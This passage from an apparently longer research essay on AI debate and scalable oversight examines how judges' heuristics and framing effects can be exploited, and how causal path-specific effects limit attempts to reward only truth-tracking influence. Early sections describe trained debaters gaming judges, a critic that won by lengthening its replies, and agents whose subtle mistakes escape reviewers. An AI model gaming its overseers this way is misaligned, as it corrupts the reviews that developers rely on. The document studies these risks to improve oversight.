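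Confirmation bias would explain this, but so would other mistakes. Participants may have treated web pages as independent confirmation of the model's answers, when the model had learned from similar pages. Or they may have trusted the model too little at first and then moved towards the level of trust its record justified. The model was wrong on only twelve questions, and the online material about those twelve may have been unusually misleading.

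One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, and the evidence is stronger if the search would usually expose a mistake. If a non-expert's search exposes 30 per cent of the model's mistakes and never casts doubt on a right answer, an empty search should raise the probability that the answer is right from 0.75 to 0.81. Someone who thinks the search would expose 90 per cent of mistakes will raise it to 0.97. A labeller could therefore treat the trust justified by the model's record as truth-tracking, and the excess confidence after an empty search as a bias.

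Justified trust can still make a judge useless for training. If a model is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge who accepts all its answers is also right 75 per cent of the time but rewards every mistake, so training does not discourage them. A debate doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the judge may be able to guess which side the model would take if asked directly. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned. The evaluator may be inclined to believe the model before checking the claim, because it is competent at other tasks.

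### Ordinary and debate-induced questions

A heuristic's record of correct verdicts comes from the questions people normally judge. Trained debaters steer the judge towards questions that arise from the debate, and they have a reason to prefer those on which the heuristic fails.

Suppose a judge uses a rule that is right on 90 per cent of ordinary questions, and a debate about a drug could turn on any one of ten smaller questions. If the rule's failures are independent, a dishonest debater has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one question on which the rule favours the wrong side. With twenty questions, the chance is 88 per cent. The rule's 90 per cent accuracy applies to questions chosen at random, whereas the debater can look for one on which the rule fails.

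An honest opponent can prevent many of these errors. If the opponent corrects the judge in four fifths of the debates where the dishonest debater finds a weak point, the judge goes wrong in 13 per cent of debates instead of 65. That is close to the 10 per cent error rate on ordinary questions. The rule's record then matters less than the opponent's ability to explain to the judge why the rule fails in this case.

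Debaters can also change what a cue means. Recognizing a city's name helps people judge its size because they hear more about large cities than small ones. But a debater could mention an obscure drug company in every speech until its name seemed familiar, and that familiarity would reflect only the repetition. Felin and Koenderink (2022), in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness*, make a related objection to research on heuristics in general. They argue that its most popular experiment, in which people compare city sizes, takes the cues as given, whereas in real situations the important cue may be small or hidden and people first have to notice it. In a debate, the debaters largely decide which cues the judge notices.

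Training also changes which mistakes a judge encounters. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines plans to have AI agents do research on AI safety. Much of this work has no clear test of success, and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Developers train the agents on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

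This could make a reviewer's record misleading. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 95 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, or 78 of the 100. If training then eliminates the kinds of mistake that the reviewer caught, similar work will contain 4 obvious mistakes and 18 subtle ones, and the same reviewer will catch only about 25 per cent of them. The work has improved, with 22 mistakes instead of 100, but a developer who still believes that review catches 78 per cent of mistakes will be far too confident in the work that passes.

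Debaters put more pressure on a judge than this, because a debater assigned to the wrong side gains from mistakes the judge misses. It will learn to introduce subtle mistakes as well as leave existing ones in. Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without measurements, and they acknowledge that many errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. However, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed a critic exploiting its judge in early runs of their 2026 training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem.

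### Heuristics that may be hard to exploit

Some cues are much harder to fake than length. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how a red deer stag decides whether to fight a rival for a group of females. The two stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and finally butt heads if neither has given up. A weak stag cannot easily fake strength when butting heads. A debate judge could similarly rely on cues that put a dishonest debater at a disadvantage, such as whether its quotations match their sources, or whether it concedes a point when the opponent asks a direct question. A dishonest debater can't make a false quotation match its source, though it may find other ways to win.

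A judge who ignores most cues also gives debaters fewer ways to interfere. If the judge follows take-the-best and the most valid cue favours one side, the other side can't outweigh it by padding a speech with weaker points. But the verdict then depends on one cue, and a debater who learns to fake it will win every time.

Competition may also neutralise a cue without anyone correcting the judge. If both debaters learn to give the longest speech the rules allow, length no longer favours either side. The judge loses whatever information length used to carry but isn't misled by it. This works only if the honest debater can use the cue as easily as the dishonest one. Frightening images don't meet this condition, because they help only the side arguing that the drug is unsafe.

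Some indirect evidence is encouraging. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and others in which more capable judge models did better, and judges did no worse when the debaters became more capable. If stronger debaters had been better at exploiting the judges' heuristics, we would expect the judges to have done worse. But as Recchia and colleagues point out, the questions did not get harder, so the more capable judges may have known the answers already.

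A direct test would train debaters against judges who use a particular heuristic, on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of questions for research on oversight: problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and finished research that the AI systems have not seen. The experimenter would measure how often the heuristic favours the correct side before and after training. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent would take about 200 independent debates at each stage, at a 5 per cent significance level and with 80 per cent power. The heuristic would count as hard to exploit if it still favoured the correct side as often after debaters on the wrong side had trained until their win rate stopped rising.

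The experimenter should also reward some debaters for making the heuristic fail. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI research, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. One successful attack would show that a heuristic is exploitable, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because a debater with more capability or training might still succeed.

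## Frames that inform and distort at once

A debater can change a verdict just by rewording a fact that both sides accept. "Ninety per cent of patients survive" and "ten per cent of patients die" describe the same trial result, but people who hear the first tend to think better of the treatment. Psychologists call each wording a frame and the resulting difference in judgment a framing effect.

### The disease problem

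In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose certain | Chose risky |
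|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. University staff and physicians reversed their preferences in the same way.

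Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. Suppose that saving n people has a value of √n, losing n people has a value of −2√n, and people weigh probabilities correctly. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1 and the gamble on saving 600 is worth 8.2, so people prefer the certain programme. In the other wording, the certain loss of 400 is worth −40 and the gamble is worth −32.7, so they prefer the gamble. The reversal comes from the curve of the square root and would occur even if losses counted no more than gains. The extra weight on losses matters more when a judge weighs a harm against a benefit, as with a drug.

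Tversky and Kahneman argue that rational choice should not depend on the frame. They compare changing the frame to moving while looking at two mountains, whose relative height should not seem to reverse. Philosophers and economists call this principle invariance or extensionality.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows how a frame can lead people to a worse choice. People made two choices side by side. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the popular options give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The other two give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better whether people win or lose. Only 3 per cent of people picked that pair, but when Tversky and Kahneman offered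 the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose it. A judge who settles the parts of a debate one at a time could make the same mistake.

The evidence for framing effects has held up better than the evidence that weather affects life satisfaction. *priming effects are fake but framing effects are real* contrasts the solid research on framing with the failures to replicate studies of priming, in which barely noticeable cues supposedly changed people's judgments. The main dispute about framing is whether people are wrong to respond to it.

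### What a speaker's wording reveals

The argument for invariance assumes that a listener learns nothing from the choice of words. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, challenge this assumption. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from which one the speaker chose.

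Let C be the fact that a treatment has more deaths than usual. If speakers are more likely to say "die" when C is true than when it is false, then by Bayes' rule

P(C | "die") > P(C | "survive").

Suppose a doctor cites the death rate 60 per cent of the time when a treatment is worse than usual and 20 per cent of the time when it is better, and otherwise cites the survival rate. A patient who starts with even odds should think the treatment is 75 per cent likely to be worse than usual after hearing "ten per cent die", and 33 per cent likely after hearing "ninety per cent survive". Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, suggest that researchers may have overlooked this inference because they imagined putting facts directly into people's heads, when people actually learn the facts from someone who has chosen how to state them.

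In a 2003 paper, McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe cups of water and medical treatments. People mentioned an attribute, such as emptiness or mortality, more often when it was above a reference point. For example, they were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full. Listeners could work out the reference point from the description.

Sher and McKenzie repeated the test with real objects. Participants rolled a secretly weighted die six times and described the result. The die had either one black side and five white sides or the reverse. When black came up three times, 83 per cent of participants described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, compared with 36 per cent if it had five. To test listeners, they gave people a full cup and an empty cup, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and hand over either "a half-full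 cup" or "a half-empty cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full than people asked for a half-full one. Follow-up questions suggested that participants hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

Wording can also reveal a speaker's opinion when there is no obvious reference point. In another experiment, participants read about a research team described as either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate in both versions. They were much more likely to report the brilliant team's successes and the incompetent team's failures. A manager who hears a team's failure rate rather than its success rate therefore has some reason to think less of the team.

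These results support a rational explanation of the simplest framing effects, in which the wording describes one attribute of one thing. For example, people rate ground beef more highly if the label says "75% lean" instead of "25% fat". A shopper who doesn't know how lean beef usually is can reasonably take "75% lean" as a sign that this beef is leaner than most. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that traditional accounts neglect inference entirely and attribute the effect to the pleasant associations of "lean".

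The disease problem is harder to explain this way. Sher and McKenzie told participants how many people would be saved and how many would die under each programme, and asked which programme they preferred. The participants then described the programmes to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. If the two preferences are equally common, a listener should think it 63 per cent likely that the speaker prefers the certain programme after hearing "200 people will be saved", and 27 per cent likely after hearing "400 people will die".

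This is information, but only about the preference of someone who knows no more about the disease than the listener does. It seems too little to justify the drop from 72 to 22 per cent in the share of people choosing the programme with the certain outcome. Speakers also tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whatever their preference, while Tversky and Kahneman described both programmes in terms of only one or the other. Sher and McKenzie call their results preliminary and leave open how much inference contributes to choices between risky options.

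### How much of the effect inference explains

Even if listeners can draw an inference from a frame, something else may cause the framing effect. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017), Leong, McKenzie and colleagues tried to isolate the inference in an experiment where 414 students imagined recruiting a basketball player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots.

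One group only rated the player's value from 0 to 10. A second group saw one of the two wordings and estimated how a typical player would perform. Each person in a third group received one of these estimates as background and then rated the player. The third group read both that he had made 40 per cent and that he had missed 60 per cent, so nobody in it saw a one-sided description.

| Measure | After "made" | After "missed" |
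|---|---|---|
| First group: player's value | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Second group: shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% |
| Third group: player's value, using the second group's estimates | 5.50 | 4.46 |

The estimates alone therefore reproduced a gap of 1.04 points, about two thirds of the original 1.51. In standard deviations, the gap was 0.40, about half the original 0.81.

Neither fraction measures how much of an ordinary framing effect comes from inference. The difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = 0.40). The third group was also given the typical player's record as a fact, which may influence a rating more than a hunch would. The researchers had called the player's record "quite unusual" so that people wouldn't simply repeat his figures as their estimates, and they acknowledge that this phrase might have amplified the effects. The experiment shows that inference alone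 can produce a framing effect, but not how often it does.

Leong and colleagues also tested whether people who already know the typical rate respond less to the wording. They asked 364 people online to rate a professional basketball prospect who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, and a medical treatment described as having 85% of patients survive for five years or 15% die within five years of starting it. Participants then took a quiz about professional basketball. The model fitted to the results predicts that wording changes the player's rating by 2.27 points for people with the lowest quiz score, but by only 0.56 for those with the highest. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference to the medical question, where the predicted changes were 2.46 and 2.38 points.

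This is what we would expect if people use a frame to fill a gap in their knowledge. But the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it, and in an unplanned analysis the pattern appeared only among women. Men showed no framing effect in the basketball question at any level of knowledge. A rival explanation, query theory, is that a frame changes which evidence people retrieve from memory first, and so how much favourable evidence they retrieve overall. Leong and colleagues think query theory can't easily explain the effect of expertise, but perhaps it can, because someone who already knows that 60 per cent is a terrible record has less need to search for reasons. A more direct test would be to tell people that a coin toss had chosen the wording. They could then infer nothing from it, so any remaining effect would have another cause.

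### Valuing one act in two ways

When listeners lack information, their response to a frame can be excused as an inference from it. *Rational framing effects* (Bermúdez, 2022) defends people who know that two descriptions refer to the same thing and still value it differently under each. The paper's main example is Agamemnon, who believes that his fleet will never reach Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

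Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Someone with truly cyclical preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can never choose a best option. Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon's preferences avoid this because people have preferences between outcomes as they describe them. A difficult decision involves several values, and each frame emphasizes one and almost hides the reasons connected with the others. A rational person should be sensitive to all the reasons, and so should look at the decision through several frames. If the resulting preferences conflict, he thinks they are still rational because the process that produced them was rational.

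Bermúdez does not extend this defence to the disease problem. People in the classic experiments typically don't notice that the options are equivalent, and they tend to back away from their choices when someone points it out. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, suggests that Bermúdez's defence may be too narrow, and that rational framing effects may occur even in many of the standard experiments.

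Other, more critical commentators objected that someone may reason sensibly from a reference point but have set it in a biased way. Another objection is that even if frames supply good reasons, people may not select their frames rationally, because their circumstances severely limit the choice. The second objection is especially strong for debate, where two debaters who want to win choose most of the frames. Agamemnon at least goes back and forth between two descriptions himself, whereas a judge may see only the descriptions that debaters have learned to use because they work.

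One can also keep much of Bermúdez's insight without saying that Agamemnon prefers an act under one name and rejects it under another. Sher and McKenzie's *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* focuses on the assumption that rational preferences are complete, meaning that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Agamemnon may not have settled how his duty to the fleet compares with his duty to his daughter. Each frame then brings out one set of reasons, and neither contradicts a settled preference, because he has none. But he still has to decide, and so does a judge who must give one verdict on a drug that helps many patients and kills some.

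### Four effects of a frame

A frame can influence a debate judge by revealing what the speaker knows, directing attention to a real consideration, changing the weight the judge gives a value, or triggering a stronger response to a loss. The wording is therefore a mixed variable, since both truth-tracking influence and bias can reach the verdict through it. How these influences are evaluated depends on which of the four standards of good judgment is used.

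| What the frame does | Accuracy | Logic and probability | Sensitivity | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the speaker's knowledge | No bias if wording varies with the facts and the judge allows for how closely | No bias: Bayes' rule requires the inference | No bias if the speaker would have described a different truth differently | Usually no bias |
| Directs attention | No bias if it corrects an oversight, bias if it crowds out something more important | Bias: the judge already had the information | No bias if the consideration would be absent from a safe drug | Usually no bias |
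| Changes a value's weight | Bias if the question fixes the weights, otherwise untestable | Bias if the judge's values are settled | Bias: the weight would change for a safe drug too | Depends on the judge |
| Triggers a loss response | Bias if it makes verdicts less accurate on average | Bias: equivalent outcomes get different values | Bias: the word "die" has the same effect for a safe drug | Bias if the judge disowns it |

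It seems harsh to call people irrational for changing their answer when a frame shifts their attention. Bermúdez describes experiments in which people chose between $5 today and $10 in a month. They became more willing to wait when the experimenters spelled out that taking the $5 meant receiving $0 in a month, and that waiting meant receiving $0 today. An ideal reasoner would not need the reminder. But if two frames lead to different answers, it follows only that at least one answer is wrong, and that may be the answer people gave when the frame let them overlook something. A labeller who treated the change as a bias could end up preserving the original oversight.

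The loss response fails the tests of logic and sensitivity, but it could still make verdicts more accurate by lowering the judge's threshold for "unsafe", as the vivid speeches did when most drugs were unsafe. Not every judge will disown the response, either. Findings more recent than the classic experiments suggest that many people see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to equivalent options, and that arguments on either side do little to change their minds.

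### Frames chosen to win

A doctor's choice of words is informative because it depends partly on how good the treatment is, whereas a debater's depends mainly on which side they have to argue. Participants whom Sher and McKenzie told to persuade someone to choose the certain programme were more likely to describe the options in terms of lives saved than participants told to argue for the gamble. A listener could infer the speaker's side from the wording, but a debate judge already knows it. Leong (2018) reports that speakers chose informative frames in a cooperative experimental condition, but two debaters compete for a reward.

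Suppose that the debater defending a drug always says "ninety per cent survive" and the debater attacking it always says "ten per cent die". Neither wording gives the judge any reason to change the odds that the drug has more deaths than usual. A judge who treats the debaters as neutral doctors will change the odds anyway. With the doctor's rates from earlier, "survive" halves the odds and "die" triples them. After hearing both, the judge has moved from even odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent, so opposing frames don't necessarily cancel out.

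A debater's choice of frame can still inform the judge if several frames would help the same side. A debater attacking a drug could say that it tripled liver deaths or that it killed 200 people. If the debater gives only the ratio, the judge can suspect that the number of deaths was small, perhaps three patients instead of one.

A judge can learn more from a debater's silence than from the wording of a claim. Suppose the defender says that 90 per cent of treated patients survive. The attacker knows how many untreated patients survive, and would mention it in 80 per cent of debates where untreated patients did better, but never where they did worse. If the attacker doesn't mention it, a judge who began with even odds should think it 83 per cent likely that treated patients did better, since 1/(1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.83. This inference depends on the attacker being competent and having enough room to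 reply. If the attacker would mention the figure in only 20 per cent of those debates, the probability falls to 56 per cent. The defender also has reasons to mention a favourable comparison, so the two silences may offset each other if neither side mentions one.

### "Ninety per cent survive" and "ten per cent die"

Suppose 1,000 people with a heart condition took a drug in a trial, and 900 were alive a year later. The defender says that 90 per cent survive, and the judge's odds that the drug is unsafe are 0.5, a probability of 33 per cent. The attacker replies, "Ten per cent die." The reply adds no facts, but it affects the judge in all four ways. The effect sizes below are invented.

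| Influence of "ten per cent die" | What happens in the judge | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's knowledge | infers that the death rate is unusually high | 1.5 | 43% |
| Attention | goes back to the trial report and notices how many died of liver failure | 1.5 | 53% |
| Weight of a value | counts deaths more heavily against the relief that survivors get | 1.4 | 61% |
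| Loss response | feels the deaths as losses | 1.3 | 67% |

The judge rules the drug unsafe. By the accuracy standard, the inference about the speaker is a mistake, because the attacker would have said "die" about any drug. The attention tracks the truth if liver deaths are more common with unsafe drugs. We also assume that the loss response makes verdicts in such debates less accurate. Without the mistaken inference and the loss response, the odds that the drug is unsafe are 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 1.05, or a probability of 51 per cent, so the verdict is still "unsafe".

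The outcome now depends on how the labeller treats the change in values. If the labeller counts it as a bias too, the odds fall to 0.75, a probability of 43 per cent, and the defender wins. If the question defines an unsafe drug as one that shortens patients' lives on average, symptom relief is irrelevant, and a judge who changes its weight has misunderstood the question. But if the question is whether the drug is too dangerous to prescribe, someone has to decide how many deaths the relief can justify. A test with known answers can't settle that unless its author has already chosen the weights.

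This calculation also uses the defender's wording as the baseline. If the attacker had spoken first, the same four influences would have appeared as ways "ninety per cent survive" made the judge too relaxed. A path-specific objective needs a default speech for comparison, and choosing either wording as the default favours one side. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe framing as an unavoidable feature of human communication, so a developer can't solve the problem by finding a speech without a frame. The calculation also assumes the four influences are separate, but they may all share one mediator, the judge's impression of how bad the death rate is.

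This exchange leaves out how many patients would have survived without the drug. If only 60 per cent would have, the drug prevented many deaths, and treating survival as a gain is accurate. If 99 per cent would have, the drug caused about 90 of the 100 deaths, and the attacker's wording is more accurate. Once a debater states the comparison, the judge no longer has to guess it from the wording, just as people who knew basketball had less need to guess what a typical player could do. The judge may still respond more strongly to the word "die", regardless of which comparison is true.

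## When the two influences cannot be measured apart

The words "ten per cent die" make an impression on a judge that may lead both to an inference about the drug and to a feeling of loss. To reward debaters only for the inference, a designer has to know the wording's effect through the inference alone, called a path-specific effect, with the feeling held as it would have been after "ninety per cent survive". If the inference and the feeling both depend on the same impression, that impression would have to take two values at once, one for each wording. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when experiments can reveal such an effect.

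### The recanting witness criterion

The criterion applies to a causal graph in which some paths from a cause to an outcome are allowed and the rest are forbidden. A recanting witness is a variable, other than the cause, that lies on an allowed path from the cause and has both an allowed and a forbidden route onward to the outcome. If the graph contains one, even the results of every possible experiment do not determine the effect along the allowed paths. If it contains none, and no hidden cause affects two of its variables, experiments do determine that effect.

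The name compares the variable to a witness who changes their story. To calculate the effect, we have to treat the variable as responding to the new value of the cause along one route and to the old value along the other.

Researchers use the term "recanting witness criterion" in two opposite ways. For Avin and colleagues, a set of paths satisfies the criterion when it has a recanting witness, so experiments cannot determine the effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the same name for the requirement that there be no witness. Readers who see the claim that experiments can determine an effect if it "satisfies the recanting witness criterion" have to check which usage the writer follows.

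Avin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers, and both treatments affect survival. Pneumonia also affects survival directly. To remove only the influence that passes through antibiotics, a researcher therefore has to suppose that AZT caused pneumonia when working out pneumonia's direct effect on survival, but that it didn't when working out the effect of antibiotics. This contradiction makes pneumonia a recanting witness. The influence that passes through painkillers can be removed without contradiction, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Removing it gives the same result as supposing that AZT had no effect on headaches.

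The painkiller example illustrates that experiments can determine an effect only if the researcher can move the blocks back along the paths until they all lie on arrows that leave the cause.

This is a problem in the drug debate if understanding the evidence alarms the judge and the designer marks alarm as delicate in a path-specific objective of the kind that Farquhar and colleagues proposed. The designer then needs to know what verdict a judge would give with the understanding produced by the vivid speech but only the alarm produced by the plain one. Understanding is a recanting witness, because it affects the verdict both directly and through alarm. The designer can avoid the problem by blocking only the arrow from the speech to alarm and allowing any alarm that comes from understanding, which also preserves the alarm that tracks the truth.

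### Two models that every experiment confuses

An example shows why no experiment can solve the problem of a recanting witness. A judge hears either "ninety per cent survive" or "ten per cent die". Let S be 1 if the judge then pays attention to the deaths and 0 otherwise. Attention determines both the inference I and the felt loss G, so I = S and G = S. The judge is wary whenever reasoning and feeling disagree, so the verdict is 1 ("unsafe") only when I and G differ.

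In an ordinary debate, I and G both copy the judge's attention, so they never differ and the verdict is always 0. To find the effect through the inference alone, we give I the value attention would have after "die" and G the value it would have after "survive". The verdict is then 1 for exactly the judges whose attention depends on the wording. The table describes two populations of judges.

| Model | Judges | Attends after "survive" | Attends after "die" | Verdict if only the inference follows "die" |
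|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | first half | yes | yes | 0 |
| One | second half | no | no | 0 |
| Two | first half | no | yes | 1 |
| Two | second half | yes | no | 1 |

The effect through the inference alone is 0 in model one and 1 in model two, the largest possible effect on this verdict. But half the judges attend after each wording in both models, and every experiment gives the same results under either model.

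| What the experimenter sets | Result in both models |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or the wording | half the judges attend, and the verdict is always 0 |
| Attention | the verdict is always 0 |
| The inference alone, or the feeling alone | the verdict is 1 for half the judges |
| The inference and the feeling | the verdict is 1 if the experimenter sets them to differ |
| Attention and either the inference or the feeling | the verdict is 1 if the experimenter sets them to differ |

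Choosing the wording as well does not change any of these results. More judges or better instruments wouldn't help distinguish the models either, because the models differ only in whether the same people would attend after "die" as after "survive", and each judge can hear only one wording first.

*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) notes that one possible solution is to return a person to the state they were in before the first treatment. In medicine, a researcher can sometimes wait for a drug to wash out of the body. A developer could reset an AI judge and give it the other wording of a speech, but nobody can return a human judge to their state before reading the first.

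The example adapts a construction from Shpitser's general proof. A hidden coin toss decides whether each judge attends, and in model two the wording "die" reverses the result. These reversals cancel out across judges, so the wording has no average effect on attention. The same problem can arise when there is an average effect. In the original proof by Avin and colleagues, the witness equals 1 for two thirds of people under one value of the cause and for one third under the other. Changing the cause changes everyone's value of the witness in one of their two models, but only a third of people's values in the other.

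The designer couldn't tell from Ruth's and Tom's verdicts which label to apply. The attention example poses a different problem, because the designer can know the correct graph and labels and still be unable to calculate the reward. An objective that rewarded only the inference would give a debater nothing for saying "die" to the judges in model one and the maximum reward for saying it to those in model two.

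### Where the inference and the feeling part ways

Whether a frame creates this problem depends on where its two influences separate. They may separate at the wording itself, so that the wording affects the inference by one arrow and the feeling by another. The wording then lies on both paths, but it isn't a witness, because it is the cause whose effect we want to know. If the inference and the feeling are distinct states that the experimenter can measure, and nothing else affects both, the average verdict with the inference from "die" and the feeling from "survive" is

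Σ P(V = 1 | i, g) × P(i | "die") × P(g | "survive"),

where V is the verdict and the sum runs over the four combinations of i and g.

For example, suppose that 30 per cent of judges draw the inference after "survive" and 60 per cent after "die", while 20 per cent feel the loss after "survive" and 50 per cent after "die". The probability of an "unsafe" verdict is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only the inference, 0.4 with only the feeling and 0.9 with both. The formula gives a probability of 0.444 for an "unsafe" verdict, compared with 0.342 for judges who hear "survive". The effect through the inference is therefore about 0.10, roughly half of the total effect of 0.20. We can calculate this even though the inference and the feeling strengthen each other's effect on the verdict.

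The calculation still assumes that a judge's inference after "die" is unrelated to the feeling the same judge would have had after "survive". Steen and Vansteelandt explain that no study design can verify such an assumption. Some statisticians therefore think graphs that include it assume too much.

The influences may instead separate later, after a state such as attention that affects both. The example with two models then applies, and experiments cannot divide attention's effect between the inference and the feeling without further assumptions. They can still determine the total effect that passes through attention. If no hidden cause interferes, they can also determine any effect that the word "die" has on the feeling directly, without changing what the judge attends to. That may be enough if the designer regards only this direct effect as a bias.

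Medical researchers have accepted a similar compromise. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a study in which Miles and colleagues examined how far the effect of HIV treatment in Nigeria depended on patients taking their medicine as prescribed. Toxic side effects influence whether patients take the medicine and can also influence the amount of virus in other ways, so toxicity would have been a recanting witness for the whole effect through adherence. The researchers therefore studied only the part of that effect that toxicity did not cause.

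A third possibility is that the inference and the feeling are one mental state. Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgments about what matters. On that view, feeling the deaths as a loss may be the same thing as judging that something important is at stake, and the graph should have one node where the designer wanted two. In the example with attention, the effect through the inference had a definite value, though experiments couldn't measure it. If there is only one state, no such value exists, so the question of how much of the verdict came from the inference rather than the feeling has no answer.

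An experimenter can sometimes show that there are two states by changing one without changing the other. Telling judges that a coin toss chose the wording might do this. If every attempt changes both, there may be only one state, or the experimenter's methods may be too crude to separate the two. Repeated failure would be weak evidence that only one state exists, because most interventions on psychological states are fat-handed, meaning that they also change things other than their target.

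### Hidden common causes and proxies

Even when the two influences branch directly from the wording, a hidden cause of both can create the same difficulty. Suppose half the judges are anxious people. An anxious judge would draw the inference after "die" and would feel the loss even after "survive". A calm judge would do neither. Suppose also that a judge rules the drug unsafe only when both the inference and the feeling are present. If each judge's inference after "die" is combined with the same judge's feeling after "survive", the correct average is 0.5. The formula multiplies one half by one half and gives 0.25.

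Shpitser extends the recanting witness criterion to such cases. A district is a set of variables linked by hidden common causes, directly or in a chain. It is recanting if an allowed path and a forbidden path from the cause both enter it, at the same member or at different ones, and both continue to the outcome. Experiments determine the path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting district. Anxiety puts the inference and the feeling in one district, and the wording has an allowed arrow into one of them and a forbidden arrow into the other.

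Not every hidden cause has this result. In one of Shpitser's examples, a patient's unmeasured general health affects both the side effects of an HIV drug and the patient's survival. Experiments can still determine how much of the drug's effect runs directly through adherence, because health affects adherence only through the side effects. They can no longer do so if another unmeasured cause affects both side effects and adherence. A designer therefore needs to know whether the judge has hidden traits and which of the judge's states they affect.

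If the inference and the feeling were correlated among judges who heard the same wording, that would suggest that something else affects both. Finding no correlation would support the assumption but not prove it, because the assumption concerns the inference after one wording and the feeling after the other.

If the experimenter can measure anxiety before the debate, they can apply the formula to anxious and calm judges separately and average the results, which gives the correct 0.5. Proximal identification is a method for when nobody can measure the hidden cause but there are two imperfect indicators of it, called proxies. For anxiety, the proxies might be a questionnaire and the judge's heart rate before the debate. Neither is accurate enough to sort the judges into the right groups, but the way the two vary together can help the experimenter correct for anxiety.

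The method's conditions are hard to meet. One proxy must have no link to the verdict except through anxiety and the states already in the graph. The other must have no link to the wording, the inference or the feeling except through anxiety. Both must reflect every difference in anxiety that matters. A questionnaire could easily break the first condition if, for instance, people who have had bad experiences with medicines score higher on it and are quicker to call a drug unsafe.

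Proxies alone do not solve the problem of a shared mediator. Even if we knew a judge's anxiety perfectly, we would still need to know the judge's attention after each of two wordings. That knowledge would help only if anxiety accounted for the whole relation between the judge's attention after one wording and after the other. Suppose a test could identify in advance the judges in model two who attend only after "die". In an experiment on this group alone, every judge would attend after "die" and none after the other wording. An experiment on the remaining judges would show the reverse. The experimenter could then tell that the wording changed every judge's attention.

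### Additive verdicts, bounds and twins

In the example with two models, the verdict depends on the combination of inference and feeling. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception to their result. Suppose the inference adds 0.4 to the chance of an "unsafe" verdict and the feeling adds 0.3, like understanding and alarm in the drug debate. If both copy attention, the effect through the inference is 0.4 times the change in the share of judges who attend. If that share rises from 20 to 90 per cent, the effect is 0.28, regardless of which judges changed.

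Small departures from addition need not change the effect much. If having both the inference and the feeling raised the chance by a further 0.1, the effect would lie between 0.27 and 0.28, depending on how many judges would attend after both wordings. An experimenter who could set the inference and the feeling separately could measure this interaction. That makes the assumption of addition easier to check than assumptions about what one judge would do under two wordings, although setting either state cleanly would be difficult.

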